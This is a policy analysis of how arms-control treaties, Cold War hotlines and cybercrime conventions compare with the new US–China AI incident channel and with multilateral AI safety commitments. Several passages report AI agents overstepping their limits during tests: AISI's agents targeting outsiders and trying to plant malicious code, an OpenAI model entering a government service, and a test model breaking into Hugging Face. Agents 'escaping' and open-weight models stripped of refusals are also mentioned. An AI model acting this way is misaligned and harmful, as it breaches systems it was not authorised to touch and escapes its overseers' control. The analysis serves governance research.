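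Borghard and Lonergan wrote before AI models could do much hacking, and the models have since changed two of these obstacles. Skill is easier to measure in a model, because testers can run two models on the same cyber range and compare the results, as AISI does. But the pace of change has become a much bigger obstacle. Models went from beating a small, undefended network to beating a hardened one in eight months of 2026, while the INF negotiators took about seven years from their first meeting to a signature.

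A later study by Helene Pleil and colleagues, reported in Computer Weekly's *Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach*, similarly found that traditional arms control doesn't suit cyber tools. Pleil suggested defining and punishing certain uses of them instead. A country could then promise not to use an exploit against hospitals without revealing the exploit.

There is a little evidence that governments can limit their use of cyberattacks without a treaty. Litwak and King recount that in March 2011 the Obama administration considered opening its air campaign in Libya with a cyberattack on the country's air defences, but held back for fear of setting a precedent that Russia and others would follow. The same administration had used Stuxnet against Iran the year before, however, so its restraint depended heavily on the target.

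Borghard and Lonergan recommended confidence-building measures. *Confidence Building Measures* (2018), their longer article from the same year, presents these as a way to reassure adversaries whose disagreements are too great for arms control.

### What carries over to AI models

The INF Treaty relied mainly on counting and destroying weapons, which would not work for AI models. Inspectors could watch a crew crush a missile and cross it off a list, but if they watched a company delete a model, they would not know how many copies remained elsewhere. A limit of 1,550 models would also be meaningless, because anyone with enough computers can turn one copy of a capable model into thousands.

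Monitoring data centres is more promising. Training a frontier model requires a very large data centre, and few organisations can build one. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites about four months as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, and about a year for the quickest plans for a gigawatt-scale site. That is less warning than battleship construction gave, but it is enough time for satellites to detect the site. However, a data centre looks the same from outside whether its owner is training a hacking model, a translation model or one that does both. Inspectors would also have to examine the work inside, which would bring them close to the trade secrets of several companies and perhaps to military work.

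States can agree to limit a technology even if it has civilian uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) notes that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree, and states have still managed to limit reactors and rockets. The more closely the forbidden activity resembles the permitted one, the harder this is. Coe and Vaynman compare a possible ban on enriching uranium with one on turning the uranium into a bomb. Enrichment takes large, slow plants that are hard to disguise, while bomb work can look like a test of ordinary explosives. Training a frontier model is like enrichment because it is big and visible. Using the finished model to prepare an attack is like bomb work, and checking for it would require far more intrusive inspections.

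New START's data exchanges and notices would transfer most easily to an AI agreement. A government could tell another when one of its companies was about to release a model above some level of hacking skill, just as Russia gave notice before a missile left Votkinsk. Governments can start giving such notices before agreeing on any limits.

The covers over the warheads are also worth copying. They let inspectors count warheads without learning how they were built. An AI equivalent would report a model's score on an agreed test without revealing its weights or the exploits it wrote. An exploit loses its value when a rival sees it, but a model that scores highly can keep finding new flaws afterwards. Sharing a test result therefore reveals much less than sharing an inventory of tools would. A rival could still learn from the score how far ahead or behind it is, and governments may want to keep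 that secret too.

However, AI inspectors do not yet have an equivalent of the neutron detector. Fujimoto and Benz stress that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides can check against the same standard. Research into the inner workings of AI models has not produced evidence that all experts would accept. Secure hardware, shared test ranges and other methods that might fill this gap are at an early stage.

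A neutral inspector could also reduce the information leaked, by looking at everything but reporting only whether a state was complying. Coe and Vaynman think this could in principle remove the dilemma, but both sides would have to trust that the inspector was impartial and that the other side's spies had not infiltrated it. The inspections in Iraq lacked that trust.

An AI agreement could ban a purpose, as the Biological Weapons Convention does. States might promise not to develop or keep AI systems for attacking civilian infrastructure. Violations would be even harder to prove than with biological weapons. Under the convention, quantity can serve as evidence of intent, because a tonne of anthrax has no peaceful explanation. Possessing an AI model would not show intent in this way, because the model that can break into a power company is also the one the company's defenders would want to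 use. Proof would have to come from a government's instructions and plans, which outsiders would probably learn about only through a leak or a defector, as they did with Biopreparat.

The convention also shows the risk of a promise that requires more of some members than of others. The United States had nothing further to give up, while the Soviet Union would have had to give up a programme it valued. Under a ban on AI attacks, Washington and Beijing would both have to give up a good deal, because each has hackers who would use the models. Critics therefore argue that AI arms control would mostly reward the side that cheats.

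These treaties are harder to apply to AI because private companies build the frontier models. Governments owned the missiles and could open their own bases to inspectors, but an American or Chinese government that accepted AI inspections would be opening company premises. The American rejection of the inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention suggests that commercial secrets can weigh heavily in such a decision. AI developers have more at stake than the drug companies did, because anyone who steals a model's weights has the whole product.

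Finally, the treaties were designed to last longer than an AI agreement could expect to stay relevant. INF inspections ran for 13 years and New START for 15, while a limit based on April's best model would have been out of date by December. An AI agreement would need a way to revise its limits often, and an orderly way to end or leave it. Finke examined eight international agreements, including the Biological Weapons Convention, and found that none set out conditions under which its purpose would be fulfilled. They mostly describe how a dissatisfied member can leave. New START allowed withdrawal three months after a state gave notice. Finke recommends four months for an agreement that caps the computing power used to train AI, roughly the time in which a rival could build a new data centre.

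## The US–China AI talks and incident channel, beside earlier hotlines

While New START was operating, Russia notified the United States whenever a new missile was about to leave the Votkinsk plant. The United States and China are starting with a similar arrangement for AI. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up an incident channel through which each government can alert the other to serious AI incidents. By early December, neither was known to have published rules for the channel or announced that it was open.

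### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The US and Chinese governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to them at a summit in California. White House and State Department officials represented the US, and a foreign ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese delegation. The two sides issued no joint statement. The White House said that the Americans had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese foreign ministry said its officials had objected to American restrictions. The two governments had not held a second round by the time Biden left office in January 2025.

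Biden and Xi reached a more definite result in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting, so neither can easily deny having agreed to it. But it was only a political commitment, and the presidents did not define human control or say how either country could check it. It also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it would not stop anyone from using AI to attack the computers that warn of a nuclear strike.

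### How AI joined the trade talks

President Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two governments discussed an official AI dialogue during the visit but did not formalise it. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts of the wider summit and finds a "mutually useful ambiguity", in which the US promoted deals while China promoted a doctrine.

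The dialogue began in New York on 20 September, three days before Xi arrived for a state visit. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier in charge of economic policy. China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), called this the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, which were in their eighth round. Bessent told reporters that the US had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work.

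During the preparations, the American side also raised the idea that AI laboratories should "police themselves". The channel would then depend heavily on the laboratories, because a government could pass on only what they had noticed and chosen to report.

AI was an odd subject for a trade negotiation. Bessent and He had the advantage of frequent meetings and direct access to their presidents. But neither runs the armed forces, the intelligence services or the agencies that defend networks, whose staff would have to interpret an alert at any hour. Including AI in trade talks also means that disputes over tariffs could disrupt the discussions about AI.

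### What the governments announced in Washington

After Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, China published a list of eight outcomes, which Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reproduces in full. The seventh sets up a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November.

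The American text is almost identical except for the name of the technology. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House as announcing a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". Superintelligence usually means AI far beyond human ability, but *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" instead. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout.

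This is mostly branding, since both texts clearly describe the same channel. It could still cause trouble if the governments argued about whether one of them should have sent an alert, because somebody could read "SI incidents" literally and exclude the models that break into networks today.

The Chinese list also includes a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention, which the two militaries would conclude "as soon as possible". The memorandum is separate from the AI incident channel, although an attack by a military's AI agent could plausibly be handled through either. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, noted that the Chinese statement gave few details and that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs.

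U.S. and Chinese officials also described the dialogue's purpose differently. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said it must not "drift toward global governance". Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, proposed in October that the two countries discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

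### Shenzhen and the missing session

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026, summarising the Treasury's text). China had not announced either topic, and an exchange of best practices would not oblige anyone to adopt them.

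Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting that year. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. Xinhua presents these as Xi's own remarks, and the only new agreement it reports is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

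The American accounts go further. Trump told NBC that the two leaders had agreed on the value of at least "minimum guardrails" but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

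The table separates the points on which the governments agree in public from those that rest on one side's word.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons (2024) | Agreed | Agreed |
| Regular dialogue on risks and benefits | Agreed; next exchange "by November 2026" | Agreed; next exchange "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |
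| Use of the term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to it | Continues to use "AI" |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent expected it | Not among the published outcomes |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump says the leaders agreed | Absent from the Shenzhen account |
| Humans in major military action | Bessent says the leaders agreed | Xi said AI must stay under human control, with no mention of the military |

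Xi's remark about human control is compatible with Bessent's account, so China may well have agreed to something like it. But Bessent has described the understanding in two ways, one requiring human involvement in any military decision and the other only in major operations. If China later broke the looser version, Washington would have no Chinese text to cite.

Even the stricter version would do little about AI hacking. An officer who tells an AI agent to take over a foreign power company has arguably supplied the human involvement, even if the agent then acts unsupervised. An intelligence service that uses AI to gain access to a power grid without damaging it could say the operation was neither major nor military.

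It is not publicly known whether the November dialogue session took place. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in his 10 November speech that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. A week later, on the eve of the summit, the governments had not announced a date for a separate session, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither Xinhua's account of the summit nor Bessent's interview after it mentions one. Officials may have met quietly, or the governments may have counted the presidents' conversation as the exchange. If officials did meet, they have announced no result.

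The presidents are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They are expected to discuss trade, especially tariff cuts and the future of the tariff truce. Neither government has announced an AI item for the meeting. The G20 as a whole is unlikely to take up AI governance, because the US has asked it not to, but the two presidents could still settle details of the channel between themselves.

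### What an alert would have to settle

Nobody has said publicly which incidents the channel covers. Bessent described it in September as a system for incidents that could threaten national security, and in November as a way for each country to report serious incidents involving its own models. The two descriptions would cover different events. In June, during an internal exercise at OpenAI, a model entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, the incident would have involved an American model but would hardly have threatened China's security.

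The opposite case is harder. Suppose a gang in a third country downloads Kimi K3 and uses it against an American hospital. The attack could threaten national security, and the model is Chinese in the sense that a Chinese company trained it. But Beijing would have no way to know about the attack, so it would have nothing to report. The American government might still want to ask about it, but neither government has said whether the channel can be used to ask about incidents as well as report them.

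The public statements also do not identify who would answer. The Treasury negotiated the channel for the US, but a network defender would not look there for help. If economic officials staff the line, they can reach their leaders quickly but will need specialists to explain what has happened. A cyber defence agency may recognise an intrusion within minutes but lack the authority to tell a foreign government anything about it.

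How quickly alerts should be sent is also undefined. Bessent speaks of prompt alerts, which could mean an hour or a week. AISI took three days to notice that its own agents were targeting outsiders, while GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about fifteen hours to take over a hardened test network. An alert that starts with a laboratory's own discovery could therefore arrive after the damage is done, and the receiving government may well notice the intrusion first.

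It is also unclear what happens after an alert arrives. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries lack a common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical accident for an attack. The published texts do not oblige the sender to stop the model, keep its records or help repair the damage. They also contain no provision for the recipient to hold back while it checks the sender's account.

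The recipient of an alert would have reason to check it, because a government caught attacking a foreign network could use the channel to claim that the attack was a test that had gone out of control. An honest sender would also take a risk, because explaining which unknown flaw a model had exploited would teach the other side how to exploit it. Both governments might therefore prefer to say as little as possible, which would leave the recipient unsure whether the incident was an accident.

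Sun Chenghao, a security researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, nevertheless told Lim and Kok that the channel could work without much trust, because the two countries need only recognise that they are both vulnerable. Sun suggested named contacts, a way of classifying incidents, and emergency procedures to clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. These proposals are fairly modest, and older agreements between hostile governments contained most of them.

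### The 1963 hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The following June, the two governments signed a memorandum on a direct link between Washington and Moscow. The link was a pair of teleprinters, not the red telephone of popular culture. Diplomats chose text because it reduces the risk of mistranslation and gives leaders time to think before they answer.

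The memorandum set out practical details that the September 2026 texts omit. Its annex specified the equipment at each end, a cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a backup radio circuit through Tangier. Each government wrote in its own language and was responsible for getting messages to its leader without delay. Operators sent test messages every hour, so they could find a fault before anyone needed the line.

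The first serious use of the hotline came on the first morning of the June 1967 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, when the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, contacted President Lyndon Johnson. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, recalled learning only then that the American end was in the Pentagon and that staff would have to connect it to the White House. Four years of tests had shown that the machines worked, but apparently nobody had rehearsed how to handle a message.

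Johnson and Kosygin exchanged about twenty messages during that war. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the Liberty, and Johnson sent aircraft from a carrier to investigate. Soviet commanders could have mistaken the flight for the start of an American attack on Egypt, so Johnson told Kosygin what the aircraft were doing. This is probably the best historical argument for an AI incident channel, because the flight was visible, the innocent explanation was true, and misreading it could have been very dangerous.

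However, Kosygin could check Johnson's message against what Soviet ships and radars observed. A government that finds an American AI agent in its bank network has less evidence. It can see the intrusion, but perhaps not whether a general ordered it or an engineer caused it through carelessness.

The 1963 memorandum created a hotline but did not require either government to use it. Washington and Moscow added that requirement in September 1971, in an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war. Each promised to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The government whose weapon was involved had to make every effort to make it harmless. Each also promised to report unidentified objects detected by its missile warning system, or signs of interference with that system,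 if these could create a risk of war.

Little of the 1971 agreement depends on nuclear physics. It specified which events required a message, how quickly to send it, and what the weapon's owner had to do next. Even an unexplained incident was enough to trigger the duty to send a message. An AI version would need that provision more than most, since a laboratory that discovers an escaped agent will rarely know at first everything the agent has affected.

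A duty to report accidents is useful only if governments obey it when doing so embarrasses them. The Soviet Union did not publicly acknowledge the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant on 26 April 1986 until two days later, after workers at a Swedish plant had detected the fallout. The 1971 agreement did not apply because it covered weapons, not power stations. Within five months, governments had negotiated a convention on the early notification of nuclear accidents, which requires a state to report the time, location and nature of an accident that could have radiological effects across a border. The United States and China both belong to it.

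India was also slow to use its hotline with Pakistan after a missile accident in March 2022, even though it had the most to explain. An unarmed Indian cruise missile flew into Pakistan by mistake. The two armies had a working hotline, but Pakistan complained that India had failed to warn it, and the Indian government did not publicly acknowledge the accident for two days. The missile did little damage and Pakistan did not retaliate. The accident resembles a runaway AI agent more closely than a deliberate nuclear attack does.

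### Rules for ships at sea

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other closely and sometimes dangerously. The American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days in May 1967. The two navies began talks, and in May 1972 their governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for encounters on the high seas.

The rules were unusually specific. Ships following another vessel had to stay far enough away to avoid hampering it. Crews could not simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at a ship's bridge. The navies used agreed signals and gave several days' warning of exercises that would endanger shipping. The agreement did not limit the number of ships or forbid the navies from spying on each other, so it was a confidence-building measure. Each navy could see from its own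 ships whether the other was following the rules.

American naval officials credited the agreement with a marked fall in dangerous encounters, although improving relations in the early 1970s may also have contributed. Naval officers from both sides met every year to review the incidents each had recorded, and these meetings continued through the 1980s, even though relations had worsened again and the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan. The officers had similar jobs and could discuss a near collision without involving their foreign ministers in an argument about who had started it.

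The 1972 agreement also had a gap, because its rules applied only to the high seas. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. The Americans were sailing through waters that the Soviet Union claimed as its own, to assert a right of passage. The navies knew how to avoid the collision, but their governments disagreed about whether the Americans should have been there.

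China and the United States have tried something similar with much less success. They agreed in 1998 to consult regularly on maritime safety. In 2014 they signed memoranda with rules for encounters at sea, and a year later they extended the rules to aircraft. The Pentagon nonetheless counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. China disputes such accounts and blames American surveillance flights near its coast.

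The rules are similar, so their wording probably does not explain the difference. The Soviet navy was becoming an ocean-going fleet in the 1970s and wanted to sail as freely near American ships and coasts as the Americans did near Soviet ones. China mainly wants the American aircraft to leave, and rules that make their flights safer also make it easier for them to stay.

The US and China each have networks that the other's models could damage by accident, so both could benefit from warnings. But the laboratories known to have let models reach outside systems in 2026 were all American except AISI. If each government reports only on its own models, the US would probably send most of the early alerts and might come to resent it.

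### The US–Russia cyber line

The closest precedent in subject matter is the June 2013 agreement between Presidents Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin to set up three communication links for cyber incidents. The two countries' computer emergency response teams would exchange technical information about threats. A secure telephone line would connect the White House cybersecurity coordinator with a senior official of Russia's Security Council. The governments could also send each other questions about serious incidents through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which had exchanged arms control messages around the clock since 1988.

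Using those centres was sensible because their staff already knew each other's formats and routinely handled notices about missiles and inspections. Someone would be on duty to receive a message about hacking. The arrangement also covered inquiries, so the victim of an attack could ask the other government about it without waiting for it to admit responsibility.

On 31 October 2016, about a week before the American presidential election, the Obama administration used this route to warn Russia against interfering. The message said that international law, including the law of armed conflict, applied to actions in cyberspace. Russia's reply was reportedly noncommittal.

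The line had worked, since the message arrived and Moscow answered, but it is much harder to say whether the message changed anything. American officials saw no large attack on voting systems on election day, though Russia may not have planned one. The message also came too late to stop Russian hackers from stealing and leaking Democratic Party emails, which they had done months earlier. The governments had created the link to clear up misunderstandings, but Washington was using it to threaten Russia over deliberate acts.

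The US had already suspended the joint working group on cyber issues, part of the wider arrangement, in 2014 after Russia annexed Crimea. The regular conversations that might have given the messages some context had therefore stopped two years before the emergency.

A phone line between American and Russian officers in Syria shows another limit of hotlines. From 2015 the officers spoke daily to keep their aircraft apart. In February 2018, when a force that included Russian mercenaries advanced on an American position, the Americans called their Russian counterparts. The call went through, but the Russian officers said the force was not theirs. The American commanders acted on that answer, and their aircraft attacked the force and killed many of its members. A government asked about an AI agent could give the same reply, truthfully or not, if a contractor or criminal group was running it.

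### Chinese lines that rang unanswered

American presidents have had a direct telephone link to China's leaders since 1998. It failed its first real test in May 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Washington said was a mistake. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts afterward, according to Lim and Kok. President Jiang Zemin did not take a call from President Bill Clinton until a week after the bombing.

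On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan and made an emergency landing on the island. The Chinese pilot died. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, a retired admiral with contacts in the Chinese military, spent hours trying to get somebody to answer his calls. China held the 24 crew members for eleven days.

The two defence ministries added their own telephone link in 2008. Kurt Campbell, the White House coordinator for Asia, complained in 2021 that such lines had rung unanswered. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with the Chinese defence minister. China refused and later said that the American use of force had not created the right atmosphere.

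The causes of these failures were mainly political rather than technical. A Chinese officer may not be able to say anything useful until the party leadership has decided on a position, which can take days. Chinese analysts also argue that hotlines encourage the US to take risks near China's coast by offering a way out if something goes wrong. On this view, staying silent puts pressure on the US. China has often treated a call as a reward for good behaviour, while the US regards it as a way to manage a crisis.

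China does sometimes answer American calls. General Mark Milley, then the top American military officer, spoke to his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and again in January 2021, because intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an American attack. Milley later told Congress that he had called to reassure the Chinese. These calls were easier than the one Austin requested in 2023, since the officers had spoken before, nothing had been shot down, and neither side had to explain itself to an angry public.

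The 2015 hotline on cybercrime adds little evidence about how hotlines work in a crisis. It was meant for stalled requests between police and ministries, and there is no well-known case in which it helped to contain a crisis.

### What the AI channel would need

Regular use seems to have mattered more than the technology. The most reliable lines carried ordinary messages as well as emergencies, so the staff knew their counterparts and a call was not unusual. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes a related argument for building a habit of talking before it is needed. For AI, the routine messages could be monthly tests, or notices that a company was about to run a large hacking evaluation with internet access. These would also quickly show whether Beijing and Washington were answering.

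Regular contact is not enough if the officials involved lack authority. The naval officers who reviewed incidents each year could discuss them frankly because their governments had already agreed on the rules. Chinese officials would probably need similar permission in advance, for example to confirm that they had received a message and say whether an incident was under investigation, before blame was settled. Even this limited reply would help a government that had just found a foreign model in its banking system.

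The channel would also need a connection to AI companies, which the older lines could mostly do without. Lim and Kok note that private companies have no part in it so far. An AI laboratory may be the only organisation that knows an agent has escaped, and it has commercial and legal reasons to delay telling anyone while it investigates. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the channel could build confidence but doubted how effectively the two countries would use it.

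Trade officials may be able to open the line, but they are poorly placed to keep it separate from other disputes. China suspended several military dialogues in August 2022 because the speaker of the US House of Representatives, Nancy Pelosi, had visited Taiwan, although the visit had nothing to do with safety at sea. A channel that is part of the tariff negotiations could stop for equally unrelated reasons. The naval agreement of 1972 lasted partly because the two navies ran it and both found it useful, even while their political leaders were barely speaking.

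## Multilateral deals on cybercrime and AI safety

Criminals now use AI models to break into networks, and hotlines between rival governments do little to stop them. Police usually need help from other countries to catch these criminals, and two cybercrime treaties oblige members to provide it. Large groups of states have also made joint promises about the safety of AI models, but most of those promises are not legally binding, and the US or China has usually stayed out.

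### The Budapest Convention

The older treaty is the Convention on Cybercrime. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in Budapest in November 2001. Thirty countries signed that day, including the United States, Canada and Japan. About 80 countries now belong, but China, Russia and India do not.

Members must make it a crime under their own laws to intentionally and without permission commit acts such as breaking into a computer, intercepting private data, damaging data, seriously disrupting a system or committing fraud by computer.

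Members must also punish people who make or sell programs "designed or adapted primarily" for such crimes, if they intend criminals to use them. Authorised security testing is exempt. The negotiators avoided some of the trouble the Wassenaar controls later caused, because their test depends on a person's intention as well as what the program does.

The treaty's provisions on evidence are the most useful to investigators. Each member keeps a contact point open at all hours. If attackers rented a server in another member country, the victim's police can ask that country to make the hosting company preserve its records for at least 60 days. The police then formally request the records, a process that often takes months. A country that refuses to extradite one of its own citizens must, if asked, refer the case to its own prosecutors.

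Russia objected to a clause that lets police retrieve data stored abroad without asking the other country's government, provided somebody with legal authority over the data agrees. Russia considered this a breach of sovereignty and campaigned for a different treaty at the United Nations.

### The UN convention and its critics

The General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* recounts that Russia had wanted it to cover "extremism" and "discrediting the authorities", but got a treaty on hacking and fraud that it plans to ratify with reservations. China and Russia signed in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not. A year later 95 countries had signed, according to a Russian prosecution official quoted in *95 quốc gia đã ký Công ước LHQ về tội phạm mạng* (2026), by the Russian state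 outlet Sputnik Việt Nam.

Signing the UN Cybercrime Convention does not bind a country. The treaty takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. In late November 2026, *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) still described the treaty as untested.

The UN treaty's hacking offences closely follow those in the Budapest Convention. Countries must also share electronic evidence of any "serious crime", defined as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years, even if it is unrelated to hacking. *Indonesia signs UN treaty to combat, prevent cybercrime* (Lai, 2026) lists online gambling among the treaty's targets. The treaty can therefore cover offences like this where national law punishes them heavily enough.

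Budapest members share evidence of ordinary crimes too. Human-rights groups object more strongly to the UN version because every government can join, including those that imprison people for criticising them. A government may refuse a request if it has strong grounds to believe the aim is to punish someone for their political opinions, religion or ethnic origin. But that government decides whether to refuse, and the person concerned may never learn of the request because it can be kept secret.

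These powers could extend to what people type into a chatbot. Police could trace a hacker through an AI company's account records, and an authoritarian government could use the same procedure to look for a dissident.

Security researchers also complain that the exemption for authorised testing does not help someone who finds a flaw in a hospital's website without being asked and then reports it. Countries may limit the offence of illegal access to people with dishonest intent, but they don't have to. A country without that limit could punish the kind of reporting that the UN norms encourage.

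Anjum and Abdalla report that in January 2026 governments failed to agree on rules for outside organisations that want to monitor how the UN cybercrime treaty is applied, and the dispute continues. Some proposals would restrict references to particular countries, which would make it hard for a campaign group to present evidence that a government was misusing the treaty. In January 2027 the UN will consider whether to negotiate an additional protocol. In *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, Propp (2026) sees this as another opportunity for Russia to try to control information.

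### Criminals who use AI models

Neither treaty needs a special rule for criminals who use AI. Illegal access is a crime regardless of the tool, so a person who tells an AI agent to break into a hospital's computer systems has committed it. The law of armed conflict is more complicated, because a volunteer hacker's legal position depends on how directly the act caused the harm.

The rule on hacking programs fits AI models less well. A company that releases a general-purpose model has not designed it primarily for crime, while someone who retrains an open-weight model to stop refusing requests and then sells it to thieves probably has. Many cases would fall in between. If a hobbyist posted the same retrained model and called it research, for example, prosecutors would have to prove what the hobbyist intended.

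The treaties barely cover accidents, because they require countries to punish only intentional acts. When AISI's agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project in July, for example, no person had intended it. A country can make careless testing a crime under its own law, but neither treaty requires it to.

How much evidence police can obtain depends largely on where the model ran. An AI company's records are the most useful. If the criminal ran a downloaded model on rented servers, the hosting company may have payment records and traffic logs. If the model ran on the criminal's own machines, police may find nothing until they seize those machines.

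Even a well-run request is too slow to stop an attack that an AI agent can finish within a day. The treaties can help punish criminals afterwards, if the country where they live cooperates. But both let a government refuse a request that it thinks would harm its sovereignty or security. Even if Russia ratifies the UN convention, a gang that works from Russia and attacks only foreigners may therefore face little risk of punishment.

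### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a political commitment by governments and companies. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face. Four research and campaign groups also signed.

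The list is open to new signatories, and official versions already differ. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. Britain's account, the Prime Minister's Office's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), mentions that the prime minister joined the meeting but does not say that he signed anything. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the areas that need urgent results, but the Canadian version omits the word from that passage.

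The terms on outside testing are weaker than they first appear. In a general passage, the signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, along with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". But developers specifically promise only to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing arrangements. A company that already lets AISI test its models would have to change very little, and one that doesn't could argue that a test was not appropriate.

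In the passage on alerts, the signatories "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way and sharing timely information about serious hacking incidents and losses of control, but they don't commit to sending alerts. They will also explore whether a new mechanism would help. The passage covers more routes than the US–China incident channel because it includes alerts between companies and between companies and governments. If a common classification follows, the next pair of governments could use it instead of devising their own.

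Developers made a firmer promise to build in ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. This promise would have applied to the test model that broke into Hugging Face in July. It does not cover downloaded copies of open-weight models. The signatories acknowledge that users remove the safeguards from these copies, but they set no rule about what developers must do before release.

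The declaration sets no deadlines and no level of risk at which a developer must stop. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA criticised it as too weak. Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign, nor did China, Google or Meta. No Chinese company is on either list.

### The network of safety institutes

The Paris signatories want to compare test results through an existing network of government testing bodies, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The bodies formed it in November 2024, after ten countries and the EU promised at a summit in Seoul that May to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea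 and Singapore among those countries, but not China.

The members compare methods for testing models, because without a shared method, two governments could test the same model and disagree about whether it was dangerous. They do not inspect each other or license models.

Pairs of members have gone further. In October 2026 Britain and Canada agreed to share information on the risks and abilities of frontier models and to explore coordinated tests, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). A month later Britain and Norway agreed to exchange testing practice on cybersecurity through their national cyber agencies. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) creates no legal rights or obligations. Both deals are modest, but they connect the people who test models with the people who defend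 networks. The US–China channel has no publicly known link of this kind yet.

### Two proposals for the whole world

China's main alternative is a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025 with Shanghai as a likely headquarters. Li presented it mainly as a way to coordinate rules and standards and help poorer countries benefit from AI, rather than as a limit on dangerous models. Many governments that could never build a frontier model may find such an organization more attractive than a testing network run mostly by rich countries. The United States is unlikely to join because it has said it opposes global governance of AI.

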